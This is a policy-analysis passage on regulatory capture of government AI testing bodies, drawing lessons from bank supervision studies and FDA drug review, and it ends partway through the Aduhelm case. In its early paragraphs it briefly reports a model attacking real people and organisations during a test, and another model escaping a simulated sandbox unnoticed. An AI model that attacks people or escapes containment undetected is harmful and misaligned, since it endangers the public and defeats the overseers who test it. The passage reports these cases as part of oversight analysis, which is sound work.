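ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services* describes the British government's 2025 memorandum with Anthropic on using Claude in public services. The memorandum also covered the supply chain for advanced AI and tools for British startups. In the announcement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to keep working closely with the newly renamed AI Security Institute. The memorandum was an agreement to explore these uses, not a contract to buy a fixed amount, so it gives little indication of how much money was at stake.

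A government that plans to use Claude in its own services has a reason to avoid a public quarrel with Anthropic. There is no sign that this led UK AISI to treat the company more gently. Eighteen months after the memorandum, the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked real people and organisations during a test, and in October it published evidence against the more reassuring explanations for the attacks.

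The US centre is more directly connected to government purchasing. NIST describes an agreement under which the centre helps evaluate models that the General Services Administration, the main federal purchasing agency, considers for a service called USAi. A role in purchasing gives the testers something that developers want and can't easily withdraw. But it also gives developers more reason to hide an adverse finding, since they may lose a sale as well as some reputation.

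The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that a government customer can have more bargaining power than the developer. Anthropic refused the department's terms and received an official warning label that could drive away other buyers. At about the same time, the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to an Axios report that Mitchell cites, so government demand for the company's products evidently did not make every official defer to it.

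### Dependence on voluntary access

The British record is the best evidence against capture through access, in which a tester softens or withholds findings to keep its access to models. UK AISI depended on Anthropic and OpenAI for unreleased models throughout 2026, yet it published findings that neither company would have chosen to advertise, and it kept doing so after the White House asked both companies to hold models back.

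The record's one weakness is that UK AISI did not name the developer of DERWENT, the model that often escaped from a simulated sandbox unnoticed. Critics should look for serious findings published in a form that shields the company responsible, and this is the closest example in UK AISI's published work. The model may have been unreleased, or the developer may have made secrecy a condition of access.

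Legal independence can't explain why the British testers have been more open than the American ones. Both work inside ordinary government departments, and neither has a statute protecting its right to publish. British ministers could presumably give an order like the one of June 2026. So far they seem to have tolerated reports that caused trouble for companies they hoped to attract, but their successors might not.

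### Industry capture or political control?

Most of what happened at the US centre in 2026 suggests political control. Officials in the White House or the Commerce Department dropped Burns, stopped the reports and brought the centre's staff closer to the president. Several of their decisions that year were plainly unwelcome to developers, including the export controls on Anthropic's models and the request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6. The preference for reports on Chinese models also fits political control better than capture, because the administration had ordered it in writing.

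The case for industry capture is weaker, and rests more on developers' opportunities to influence the testing bodies than on any known act. Developers can withhold models from UK AISI, they have hired at least one former head of a testing body, and one of them benefited from anonymity in the report on DERWENT. But there is no evidence in any of these cases that a developer asked for gentler treatment. The small American budget and Fall's unexplained resignation both weakened the centre, but neither is evidence of capture.

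Political control could still turn out to be indirect industry influence. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's "susceptibility to outside interests" undermines trust in its oversight of AI. Transformer reports that business leaders joined the June struggle over Anthropic's models and that a presidential economic adviser pressed for terms friendlier to industry, which makes indirect influence plausible. If a message emerged in which a developer asked Cairncross to end the public reports, it would change the verdict on that decision. OpenAI's public support for the centre is some evidence that it made no such request, but companies' private lobbying doesn't always match their public positions.

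Which law would help depends on which explanation is right. A law that guaranteed testers access to every new model would protect them from a developer's retaliation but would not have prevented the June order. A legal right to publish would have been more useful to the American testers. A developer deciding whether to confide in them would also want to know how widely its information could be shared within the White House.

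## What does bank supervision show about long relationships?

Bank supervisors oversee particular firms continuously, in some cases for decades. They have wide discretion and, unlike AI testers, a legal right to inspect those firms and obtain information. Studies generally find that closer supervision makes banks safer, but supervisors have also deferred to banks and left serious problems uncorrected. Since the law protects their access, this suggests that fear of losing access is not the only reason officials go easy on firms.

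### How bank supervision works

Regulation sets rules for many banks at once, while supervision concerns how one bank is run. In *Evolving Bank Supervision* (Hsu, 2024), Michael Hsu, then head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), compared regulation to speed limits and supervision to safe driving. In the United States, the OCC supervises banks with a national charter. For a bank with a state charter, the state shares supervision with either the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which is the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which repays insured depositors when a bank fails.

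A bank can obey every rule and still be in danger. Outsiders can't tell how carefully it checked its borrowers, and careless loans may perform well until a recession. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, a 2026 assessment of the whole system, Daniel Tarullo therefore describes supervisors as people who look for risks that the rules have missed. Tarullo oversaw supervision at the Fed after the 2008 crisis.

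The largest banks have their own teams of examiners, who monitor them all year. Smaller banks get a visit every 12 or 18 months. Examiners read loan files, question managers and rate the bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six points:

- capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses
- the quality of its loans and other assets
- management
- earnings
- liquidity, its ability to pay out cash at short notice
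- sensitivity to market prices

The rating is called CAMELS, after the initials of its components. The public never sees it, but a poor rating raises the bank's insurance premiums and can delay a merger.

Examiners who find a weakness usually send the bank a private notice called a "matter requiring attention". The bank plans a fix, and the examiners track its progress. If the bank does too little, the agency can issue a public order, restrict the bank's growth, fine it or remove its managers. Tarullo adds that banks fix problems much more diligently when they need approval for a merger, because delay then costs them money.

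For its first century, the OCC could close a bank that broke the law but had few milder penalties, and closing a bank was often too drastic to be a believable threat. In 1966 Congress let supervisors order changes and remove bank officials. In 1978 it broadened the removal power and let supervisors impose fines.

### What confidentiality protects and what it hides

Supervisors defend secrecy mainly as a way to get banks to talk. In *Clinical supervision*, a speech given as head of Britain's bank regulator, Sam Woods (2026) compares the supervisor to a doctor, whose patients mention symptoms early because they trust the doctor. This is a practitioner's judgement, not a measured result. Banks also have a special reason for secrecy, since a published warning could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money and cause the failure it warned about.

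The same secrecy makes it hard to notice when supervisors are too lenient. A bank that thinks its examiners are too harsh can complain to their superiors or to a friendly member of Congress, but it has no reason to complain if they are too lenient, and the public doesn't know. The damage may take years to appear, and by then the examiners may have moved on. Tarullo also points out that secrecy lets the heads of an agency relax its policy without changing a rule, for example by demanding more proof before examiners may act.

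American law partly makes up for this after a bank fails. Since 1991 each agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, has had to investigate any failure that causes a large loss to the deposit insurance fund, with the threshold now set at $50 million. The resulting reports show outsiders much that they would otherwise never learn, but they cover only banks that failed, not banks that supervisors saved or cases where lax supervision happened to do no harm.

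Publishing everything might not help. Tarullo suspects that supervisors would then write less down and tell banks more in conversation, which would leave even the inspector general with fewer records to review.

### What happens when a different examiner arrives?

Under a 1994 law, state and federal examiners alternate at many state-chartered banks every 12 or 18 months. The schedule doesn't depend on the bank's health, so researchers can compare how two agencies treat the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) did this with examinations from 1996 to 2010 and found that federal examiners were much tougher. The version published in 2014 found the same.

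| Change in a bank's rating | Made by federal examiners | Made by state examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades, where the Fed alternated with a state | 73% | 27% |
| Downgrades, where the FDIC alternated with a state | 60% | 40% |
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

The gap was widest for the management rating, which leaves examiners the most room for judgement. States whose examiners were especially lenient compared with federal ones had more bank failures, and a lenient state rating for a particular bank made later distress more likely. This makes it hard to argue that the state examiners simply understood their local banks better.

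The study also found that the same banks reported more overdue and unpaid loans, held more capital and earned lower profits during federal turns. A change of examiner doesn't make borrowers stop paying, so the banks had probably been slow to record some of their bad loans. Each extra quarter of federal oversight had a small effect, equal to 3–5% of a bank's usual variation. Some changes began shortly before the federal examiners came, which suggests that banks adjusted their books to prepare for stricter oversight.

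Agarwal and colleagues found that local unemployment explained the states' leniency more than any other factor. State examiners seemed reluctant to press banks when their own region was struggling, and some states also lacked money and trained staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient because they wanted bank jobs, though their 2012 draft had named capture by the industry as a partial explanation. Concern for local jobs and concern for local banks can lead to the same lenient rating, so the motive is hard to establish even with thousands of examinations to compare. A government that hopes AI companies will invest in its country may have similarly mixed motives.

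State and federal examiners both kept returning to the same banks, so the study measures the effect of who employs the examiners, not of how long they have known the bank. It is therefore not proof that rotating examiners prevents capture. Before the 1994 law, state and federal examiners both oversaw these banks in every period, and supervision was stricter than when they took turns. Alternation reduced paperwork, but it also gave banks periods without the tougher examiner.

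Beyhaghi and colleagues (2026), whose work Tarullo cites, found that examiners become stricter after periods of stress and more permissive when the economy is growing. Rotating individual examiners would not solve this problem if a whole agency relaxes in good times, because a new examiner from the same agency will probably be relaxed too.

The OCC nevertheless applies rotation rules and term limits to many examiner posts. Hsu gives several reasons, including better training and succession planning. The lead examiners at the large banks it supervises averaged 29 years of experience at the agency, so an agency can evidently rotate its examiners and still have experienced ones. Examiners who rotate to another bank can still use most of their skills, although their knowledge of the first bank's people and systems is less useful there.

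### Does closer supervision make banks safer?

The best evidence that supervision matters comes from an office move that drove away most of the supervisory staff. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2021) studied American thrifts, savings institutions that mostly lent for housing. In September 1983, the office that supervised thrifts in five southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas at short notice, for reasons unrelated to the thrifts' health. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned rather than relocate. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. A few years later, three thrifts per supervisor was considered the normal maximum.

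The rules did not change, and federally chartered thrifts in other regions followed the same ones. Yet thrifts in the affected region moved about 7 percentage points more of their assets into risky property investments. They also grew faster and used accounting tricks to make their capital look larger, according to a 2018 version of Kandrac and Schlusche's study. More of them failed, and their failures cost the insurance fund more, partly because the remaining officials were slow to close insolvent thrifts. Similar commercial banks in the same states, which had a different supervisor, did not show this pattern. About two years after the move, officials brought in examiners from other parts of the country, and the extra risk-taking stopped, according to Kandrac and Schlusche's 2017 draft.

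This is strong evidence that firms behave differently when almost nobody supervises them, even if the rules stay the same. It is weaker evidence about ordinary differences in supervision, because two people for 500 firms is an extreme case and thrifts had only recently gained permission to make many of these investments.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) studied smaller differences in supervision. The Fed divides the country into 12 districts, and each district's supervisors spend extra time on its largest banks. A medium-sized bank can be among the largest in one district, while a similar bank ranks lower in a district with more large banks. According to Liberty Street Economics (2016), the New York Fed's research blog, an early version of the study found that a district's five largest banks received 15–50% more supervisory hours than banks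 of similar size outside the top five.

The banks that got more attention from supervisors had bad-loan ratios roughly 15–25% lower than those of similar banks they were matched with. Their earnings were steadier, especially when the industry was doing badly, and they did not grow noticeably more slowly or earn noticeably less. Hirtle and colleagues estimate that a 20% increase in supervisory hours was associated with a 9–10% fall in the volatility of earnings. They can't say which supervisory activities produced these results, and they acknowledge that unmeasured differences between the banks might explain part of them.

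The banks with the most supervisory contact were the safest, which is evidence against the idea that contact by itself makes officials soft. But hours measure how hard supervisors worked, not how long they had known the bank. A new team that works late could therefore score higher on attention than an old team that no longer asks awkward questions.

Most of these researchers had a stake in the subject. Hirtle, Kovner, Plosser and Lucca worked at the New York Fed, and Kandrac and Schlusche worked at the Fed's board in Washington. Outsiders can rarely obtain ratings or data on supervisory hours, so research on supervisors depends heavily on the agencies' own employees. This is less of a concern for the thrift study, because thrifts had to publish much of what it measures and it examined an agency other than the Fed.

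### Do supervisors go easy on future employers?

Sheila Bair, who led the FDIC during the 2008 crisis, called for a lifetime ban on regulators joining financial institutions they had regulated, according to PBS. Such proposals stem from the fear, also found in De Chiara and Schwarz's theory, that officials will be lenient in the hope of a well-paid job.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, traced the careers of 34,064 current and former bank regulators using data from a professional networking website. They found that more regulators moved to the private sector when enforcement was strict, whereas they would have expected fewer to move if banks rewarded leniency with jobs. The finding fits what they call "regulatory schooling", in which banks hire regulators for their knowledge of the rules, which is worth most when enforcement is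 tough.

Schooling carries its own risk, since officials who expect to sell their expertise may prefer rules so complicated that banks need experts. Lucca and colleagues could not test for this. They also compared whole states and years, so they could have missed an examiner who softened one report and then joined the bank concerned. They call part of their evidence "naïve". The study is evidence against the revolving door as a general explanation for weak supervision, but it does not rule out misconduct by individuals who moved between regulators and banks.

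Agencies also struggle to keep their staff. About 88% of those who became regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three years, but only 64% of those who started two decades later did. The best educated tended to leave soonest. A lifetime ban on bank jobs might make recruitment harder still, and a similar ban would probably hurt AI testing bodies more because they hire from a far smaller pool.

### Deference at the New York Fed

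The New York Fed supervises several of the world's largest banks. After the 2008 crisis, its president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described a culture in which staff deferred to the banks and were afraid to speak up to their own superiors. It recommended hiring people willing to ask difficult questions. The New York Fed kept the report private, and the public learned of it later through the papers of the official commission on the crisis.

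Carmen Segarra, one of the examiners hired afterwards, joined the team at Goldman Sachs in late 2011 and secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014. In one, examiners discussed a meeting with Goldman about a deal that their team leader had privately called legal but "shady". One examiner worried that too much criticism would discourage Goldman from disclosing such things in future.

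Segarra had also concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate policy on conflicts of interest, and refused to change this finding when a superior objected. The New York Fed fired Segarra in May 2012 but denied that the finding was the reason. Goldman said it did have a policy, and a judge dismissed Segarra's lawsuit. The published extracts are good evidence of how at least one examiner thought, but because they come from one side of a dispute, they reveal little about how often examiners behaved this way.

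Goldman could only have become less forthcoming, since it could not have barred the examiners from the building, but that was enough to worry an official with some of the strongest information rights in government. A right to documents helps most when officials know what to ask for. Otherwise, they rely on the bank to volunteer information, which it can stop doing without breaking a rule. In the tester's condition, q should therefore include the risk of losing voluntary information as well as the risk of losing access. A law that guaranteed access to AI models would lower q, but not to zero.

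### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 after supervisors had noticed some of its problems and overlooked others. It served technology start-ups and had quadrupled in size within a few years. Its deposits were 94% uninsured, compared with about 45% for the industry, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. SVB had put much of that money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose in 2022. At the end of that year it had $15 billion of capital on its books, but about minus $3 billion at market prices.

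The accounting rules for a bank of its size let SVB leave most of these losses out of its regulatory capital, so it looked comfortably safe on paper. Supervisors are supposed to catch this kind of danger. Tarullo, drawing on official reviews and on supervisory letters that the Fed released, finds that SVB's supervisors focused on its procedures for managing liquidity and paid too little attention to how much liquidity it had. In July 2022 the bank fell short of a required 30-day cash buffer. Its managers said the shortfall was "operational" rather than real, and the supervisors apparently accepted this.

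The supervisors were also slow to act on the weaknesses they did find. When the bank's own models gave worrying results, SVB changed the models' assumptions instead of its investments, and the supervisors did not respond quickly or firmly. SVB also had no chief risk officer for most of the year before it failed. On 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were expected to withdraw another $100 billion the day after, when regulators closed the bank.

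Tarullo thinks the usual explanations of capture, that examiners become friendly with banks or hope to work for them, surely fit some individuals but explain little in general. He puts more weight on how agencies treat their own staff. Agency heads give examiners a list of priorities. Examiners are safe if they work through the list, but one who pursues a concern outside it may lose time and be overruled. If the bank learns that the examiner was overruled, it may stop listening to that examiner. Tarullo asked many supervisors whether they feared being blamed for a future bank failure. They generally answered that a failure was a remote possibility, while their superiors' displeasure was immediate.

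The SVB record is consistent with this account but can't confirm it. The reviews contain little about the supervisors' internal discussions, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay came from examiners and how much from superiors who were slow to approve tougher action. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. Still, Tarullo noticed that the 2023 reviews contained much of what the Fed's internal reviews had found after 2008. The Fed had correctly identified its faults but still had many of them over a decade later.

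### The American debate in 2026

Tarullo concludes that supervision does real good but tends to fail seriously from time to time, even when the people in charge want it to be strict. Politics is part of the reason. In 2006 the bank agencies proposed guidance to restrain lending on commercial property, and members of Congress from both parties complained that it would hurt growth. More than 500 banks failed in the years that followed, many with heavy losses on such loans. Few voters want less credit in good times, just as few will object if a developer releases an AI model a month early.

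The Trump administration's appointees have been narrowing supervision since 2025. The OCC and the FDIC proposed to define unsafe banking mainly by whether a practice is likely to cause material financial harm. The Fed announced plans to cut its supervisory staff by 30%. Under its revised ratings, a large bank can count as "well managed" even if its governance is deficient. In April 2026 the Fed began requiring special approval for reviews that compare one practice across several banks, which can reveal a risk that looks harmless at any single firm.

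The new leaders argue that examiners spent too much time on paperwork and too little on financial danger. They are partly right. SVB's supervisors studied its procedures while its finances collapsed, and Hsu, who served under the previous administration, also warned against box-ticking. Tarullo accepts the complaint but calls the remedy "badly misguided", because weak risk management is often the only visible sign of a future loss. The remedy's effect may remain unknown until the next shock to the banks.

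The agencies have also become less independent. All three fund themselves, so Congress can't cut off their money as it can the US centre's. But on 29 June 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down the protection against dismissal that Congress had given the heads of another independent agency. Tarullo expects the ruling to apply to the OCC and the FDIC, though probably not the Fed, and adds that the president's appointees had accepted White House control even before the ruling. Long legal traditions have therefore protected bank supervisors from politics less than one might have expected, and the American AI testers never had such traditions.

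### What carries over to AI testing?

Firms report more bad news to officials who are likely to find it anyway, and this is the banking finding that applies best to AI testing. Banks recorded more of their bad loans under the tougher examiners, who could open the loan files. In the developer's condition, this corresponds to a higher p, the chance of discovery. An AI tester who sees a model but not the developer's internal test results is like an examiner who may talk to the bank's customers but not read its files. Without those results, even a strict and independent tester would probably get less disclosure than a bank examiner does.

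The comparison with banking is weaker on penalties. Bank examiners can ask politely because banks know they may be penalized if they refuse. AI testers are in much the same position as the Bank of England was before 1979, supervising largely through personal influence. In the 1920s its governor, Montagu Norman, wanted Barclays and Lloyds to give up overseas businesses he thought dangerous. The banks disagreed, and Norman could only deny those businesses the use of the Bank of England's facilities, which had little immediate effect, as Woods recounts. By the 1970s as few as six people may have been working directly on supervision. Parliament gave the Bank formal powers after a string of failures. Informal supervision had lasted for decades, but it was weakest when a bank had a strong reason to refuse.

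The American government deals with AI developers much as the early OCC dealt with banks. Officials can make private requests, and in June 2026 they showed they could take two models off the market, but they have few options in between. A developer may reasonably doubt that officials would pull a model over a moderate problem, and may fear that response too much to tell them about a serious one.

Banking also has common measures that AI testing lacks. Agarwal and colleagues could compare the two kinds of examiner because both rated the same banks on the same five-point scale, and they could then check the ratings against later failures. AI testing has no agreed rating for how dangerous a model is, and the tests change as models improve. The United States also has five developers under agreement, compared with thousands of banks, so a researcher would need many years of releases to tell whether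 a tester was lenient or just lucky.

The small number of developers matters to the testers too. A bank can't refuse examination, but it can sometimes choose its examiner by changing its charter. Agarwal and colleagues note that the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007, after its previous ones had objected to some of its practices. Banks that change supervisors typically get a better rating from the new one, according to a 2011 study by Rezende that Hirtle and colleagues cite. A supervisor with hundreds of banks can lose one to a more lenient rival without much harm. Losing Anthropic or OpenAI would harm UK AISI much more, and either company could offer its next model to the American testers alone.

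## What does drug regulation show about close contact?

A company that wants to sell a new medicine in the United States has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whereas a bank can sometimes switch to a more lenient supervisor. The FDA can require the company to hand over its trial results and can keep the drug off the market. AI testers usually have neither power, so drug regulation shows how repeated dealings work when the public body is the stronger party. FDA reviewers learn a great deal about new drugs, but companies have passed on little of the reviewers' criticism to the public. In one well-documented case, FDA officials worked so closely with a company that they wrote part of its argument for approval.

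### How drug companies deal with the FDA

Drug companies and the FDA are in contact for years before the FDA decides whether to approve a drug. Companies can ask for formal meetings while they plan and run their trials, and FDA staff are supposed to send them minutes within 30 days. The phase 3 trials, which are the last and largest, are meant to confirm that the drug works and reveal its side effects. The company then submits its data, and FDA doctors and statisticians analyse it. The FDA may also consult a committee of outside experts, whose advice it usually follows but can ignore.

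If the FDA won't approve an application as it stands, it sends the company a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. It can also turn an application away at the start with a refuse-to-file letter. The company can fix the problems and resubmit after either letter, so a refusal often leads to another round of review.

For two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limits for reviewing new drugs, and critics complained that it was too slow. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) describes the deal that Congress, the industry and patient groups then made. Companies would pay fees so that the FDA could hire more reviewers, and the FDA would work to deadlines. The deadlines are six months for the most important drugs and, since 1997, ten months for most others.

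The fees have become a large part of the FDA's income. They paid for about half of the $680 million it expected to spend on new drug reviews in 2008, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites ProPublica figures showing that the industry's share of the FDA's review budgets for branded and generic drugs rose from 27% in 1993 to 75% in 2017. A single company gains little influence by paying, since it has to pay to get a review. The industry has more influence collectively, because Congress has to renew the arrangement every few years and companies can press for new terms.

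### What companies say about a refusal

For many years the public rarely saw the FDA's refusal letters and had to rely on the companies' accounts of them. *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (Lurie and colleagues, 2015) measured how much those accounts left out. Peter Lurie was an FDA associate commissioner, so his team could read the confidential letters. They studied all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. According to RAPS's *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency*, the researchers split each letter into statements, one for each problem, and looked for the same statements in the company's press release.

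| Content of the FDA's letters | Number | Matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements on whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements on safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new clinical trial | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting more deaths among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

Eleven of the letters led to no press release, and another 13 led to one that matched nothing in the letter. So in 39% of cases, no press release gave any of the FDA's reasons.

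The overall figure of 14% probably makes companies look worse than they were, because nobody expects a press release to repeat every minor point. But companies were no more forthcoming about safety than about other subjects. Their failure to mention a higher death rate is the hardest omission to excuse.

The FDA's letters drew on data that the companies had submitted, so a company could tell officials about deaths in its trial and leave them out of its press release. The company needed the officials' approval, and they could examine the data, but patients and investors couldn't check the press release against the letter. This helps to explain why unravelling, which depends on outsiders being able to check companies' claims, did not force companies to publish more.

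A later FDA team found even less disclosure when it examined 103 refuse-to-file letters (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*). Companies publicly acknowledged 16 of the letters and disclosed 35 of the FDA's 644 reasons for refusal, or 5%, although most of the reasons were scientific. Outsiders may be less likely to know that such a letter exists, and Dye's theory predicts that a company is more likely to stay silent when outsiders can't tell whether it has any news.

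Both studies came from the FDA, whose letters the companies had summarised, and outsiders couldn't repeat the counts. The studies also can't show what companies kept from the agency. Still, they are the most direct evidence available that a firm can be open with officials but not with the public. An AI developer that summarises a government test of its own model is in much the same position as these drug companies. OpenAI's account of the flaws that American testers found in ChatGPT Agent may have been complete, but readers had no official report to compare it with.

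### The FDA starts to publish its letters

The FDA's European counterpart already had to publish its reasons for rejecting a drug (Clinical Research News, *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA*, 2015). According to The Rheumatologist, Lurie thought publishing the FDA's rejection letters would clear up misconceptions but would probably require a change in the agency's regulations. Two years later, officials were still citing those regulations when reporters asked about the letters (Brennan, *FDA Transparency*, 2017).

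On 10 July 2025 the FDA released more than 200 refusal letters for applications made between 2020 and 2024. It called this "radical transparency", but Wicks and Butler (2025), in *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*, pointed out that most of the letters were already in its public approval files. All of them concerned products that the FDA later approved, so they were probably the least embarrassing refusals in its archive.

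The release on 4 September was more important. It contained 89 previously unpublished letters, issued since 2024, about pending or withdrawn applications. The FDA had never before made such letters public, according to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025). The FDA also promised to publish new letters promptly. When it approves a drug, it will publish all the earlier refusal letters for that application, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA releasing Complete Response Letters for drugs and biologics*. The FDA may still withhold information it treats as confidential and commercial, a category that the consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills News wants it to narrow.

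Nobody seems to have measured yet how companies have responded. Their press releases should become more complete now that journalists can compare them with the letters, and repeating Lurie's count would show whether they have. FDA reviewers might also respond by writing blander letters and making their sharper criticisms by telephone, as Tarullo fears bank examiners would do if their reports became public.

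Publication carries less risk for the FDA than for AI testers. A drug company that dislikes seeing its refusal letter online still has to submit its next set of trial results, but an AI developer doesn't have to submit its next model for testing.

### Do deadlines lead to worse decisions?

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later had a severe safety problem, meaning that the drug left the market or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The FDA disputed their data. Carpenter acknowledged missing four or five warnings but said the FDA's own records had missed "a whole bunch", and published corrected figures with the raw data. Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* also gives results that include two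 more years of approvals.

| Version of the analysis | Approved just before a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 1993–2005 | 14% | 3% |
| Corrected, 1993–2005 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |
| Extended to 2007 | 20% | 9.7% |

The percentages are based on small numbers. In the corrected version, about 13 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with about 11 of the others, so a few errors could change the result noticeably. The gap also narrowed from nearly fivefold to about twofold as Carpenter corrected and extended the data.

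Carpenter and colleagues studied the question again in 2012, using a longer period and more measures of safety. They found that approvals clustered just before deadlines and that these approvals led to more withdrawals, warnings and safety alerts. Evidence from advisory committees suggested that reviewers were cutting short the last stage of their work, when they settle the label and plan how to manage risks. The incentives make this plausible, since everyone can see at once when an agency misses a deadline, but the harm from a poor decision may take years to appear.

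Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reanalysed the 2012 data and reported that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant" once they had corrected errors and allowed for other differences between drugs. Nardinelli, an FDA economist, had also criticised the 2008 study. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) later gave Carpenter some support. Of the 222 new drugs and biological treatments it covered, all approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, 32% had a safety event after approval. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of events (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

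In the 2017 study, products that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, perhaps because the evidence for them was unusually clear. Speed alone therefore doesn't seem to be the problem. Officials can also rush without pressure from industry. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at these times cause more harm. The surges apparently happen because officials want to finish their work by these dates. A critic who saw only the hurried approvals might mistake them for capture.

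Even if no reviewer favours them, companies can benefit from deadlines they helped to negotiate. The 30-day limit in the American executive order on AI puts testers in a weaker position than FDA reviewers, who can at least refuse an application if they run out of time.

A deadline that comes without money also takes staff away from other work. In 2008 the FDA's commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, complained about a new 180-day limit on answering certain petitions. The law had brought no extra resources, so the agency had to "reprioritize within existing resources", according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The US centre has a small budget and could easily face the same problem.

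### When the same inspector comes back

Researchers can study familiarity more closely in factory inspections than they did in the studies of bank supervision, because they can see which FDA investigator visited which plant. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017) used 4,767 inspections of medical device factories over seven years to test whether a bad inspection predicted that the plant would later recall a product.

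Inspection results were a useful guide when the investigator was new to the plant but became unreliable on repeat visits by the same person. The risk of a recall also rose with repeat visits, whatever the investigator had concluded. According to Citeline's *BFFs With FDA?*, it was 21% higher after a second visit by the same investigator and 57% higher after a third. If a plant starts with a 10% chance of a recall in a given year, these increases would raise it to about 12% and 15%.

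George Ball explained the pattern as a risk of complacency in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Rotating FDA inspections at manufacturers to reduce medical device recall rate* (2017). But the inspection data can't show what the investigators were thinking, and managers may have learned what a particular investigator looks for. The FDA may also have sent investigators back to plants it was already worried about, which would raise the recall rate without any complacency, though it wouldn't so easily explain why the inspections stopped predicting recalls. The figure for third visits is the least certain, because only 285 of the 1,570 repeat visits listed in Ball and colleagues' appendix were an investigator's third or later visit to the same plant.

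INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) reports that rotating investigators would prevent an estimated total of about 100 recalls a year, or 20%. The estimate assumes that inspections by investigators newly assigned to a plant would turn out like the first visits in the data. Rotation is also easier for the FDA than it would be for an AI testing body. Factories have much in common, so a new investigator can start work quickly, and the FDA has far more people to choose from.

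The study weakens the argument that testers who have examined a company's last four models will do better on the fifth. They will probably work faster and ask fewer basic questions, but they may also repeat the tests that worked before, and the company's engineers will know those tests too. Much of an AI tester's work consists of standard, scored tasks, which leave less room for a friendly judgement than a factory investigator has, although deciding what else to look for still depends on the individual tester.

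### Jobs and payments after the review

Some reviewers go on to work for the companies whose products they once judged. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the careers of 55 FDA reviewers of cancer and blood disease drugs and found that 15 later worked or consulted for the industry. The review also reports that 66 of 107 physicians who advised the FDA on drug approvals later received payments from drug companies.

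These numbers show that opportunities for reward are common. They don't show that anyone earned a reward through leniency, because they don't compare the decisions of people who later took industry money with those of people who didn't. Companies might well have paid the physicians who advise the FDA anyway, because they are prominent specialists. Tabakovic and Wollmann's study of patent examiners remains better evidence on whether leniency is rewarded.

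### The approval of Aduhelm

Aduhelm is an antibody that reduces amyloid plaque, a protein build-up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 its maker, Biogen, stopped two phase 3 trials after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. Two months later, at a conference in Philadelphia, Biogen's head of research, Alfred Sandrock, discussed the results with Billy Dunn, who ran the FDA's neuroscience office. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, in June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data in a joint working group.

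Staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and the Committee on Energy and Commerce later spent 18 months investigating what followed and reviewed more than 500,000 pages of documents. Their report, *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020, or more than two a week. More than 40 were meetings of the working group. The true total is unknown because the FDA didn't keep a full record. For at least 66 calls and email exchanges, there was no official record of what the two sides discussed. An FDA reviewer told the investigators that Biogen wrote up the working group's meetings and emailed its notes to the agency.

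The treatment of colleagues who disagreed is more worrying than the number of contacts. In September 2019, an FDA statistician told an internal meeting that the trials did not provide substantial evidence that the drug worked. Around October, the working group stopped inviting the statisticians.

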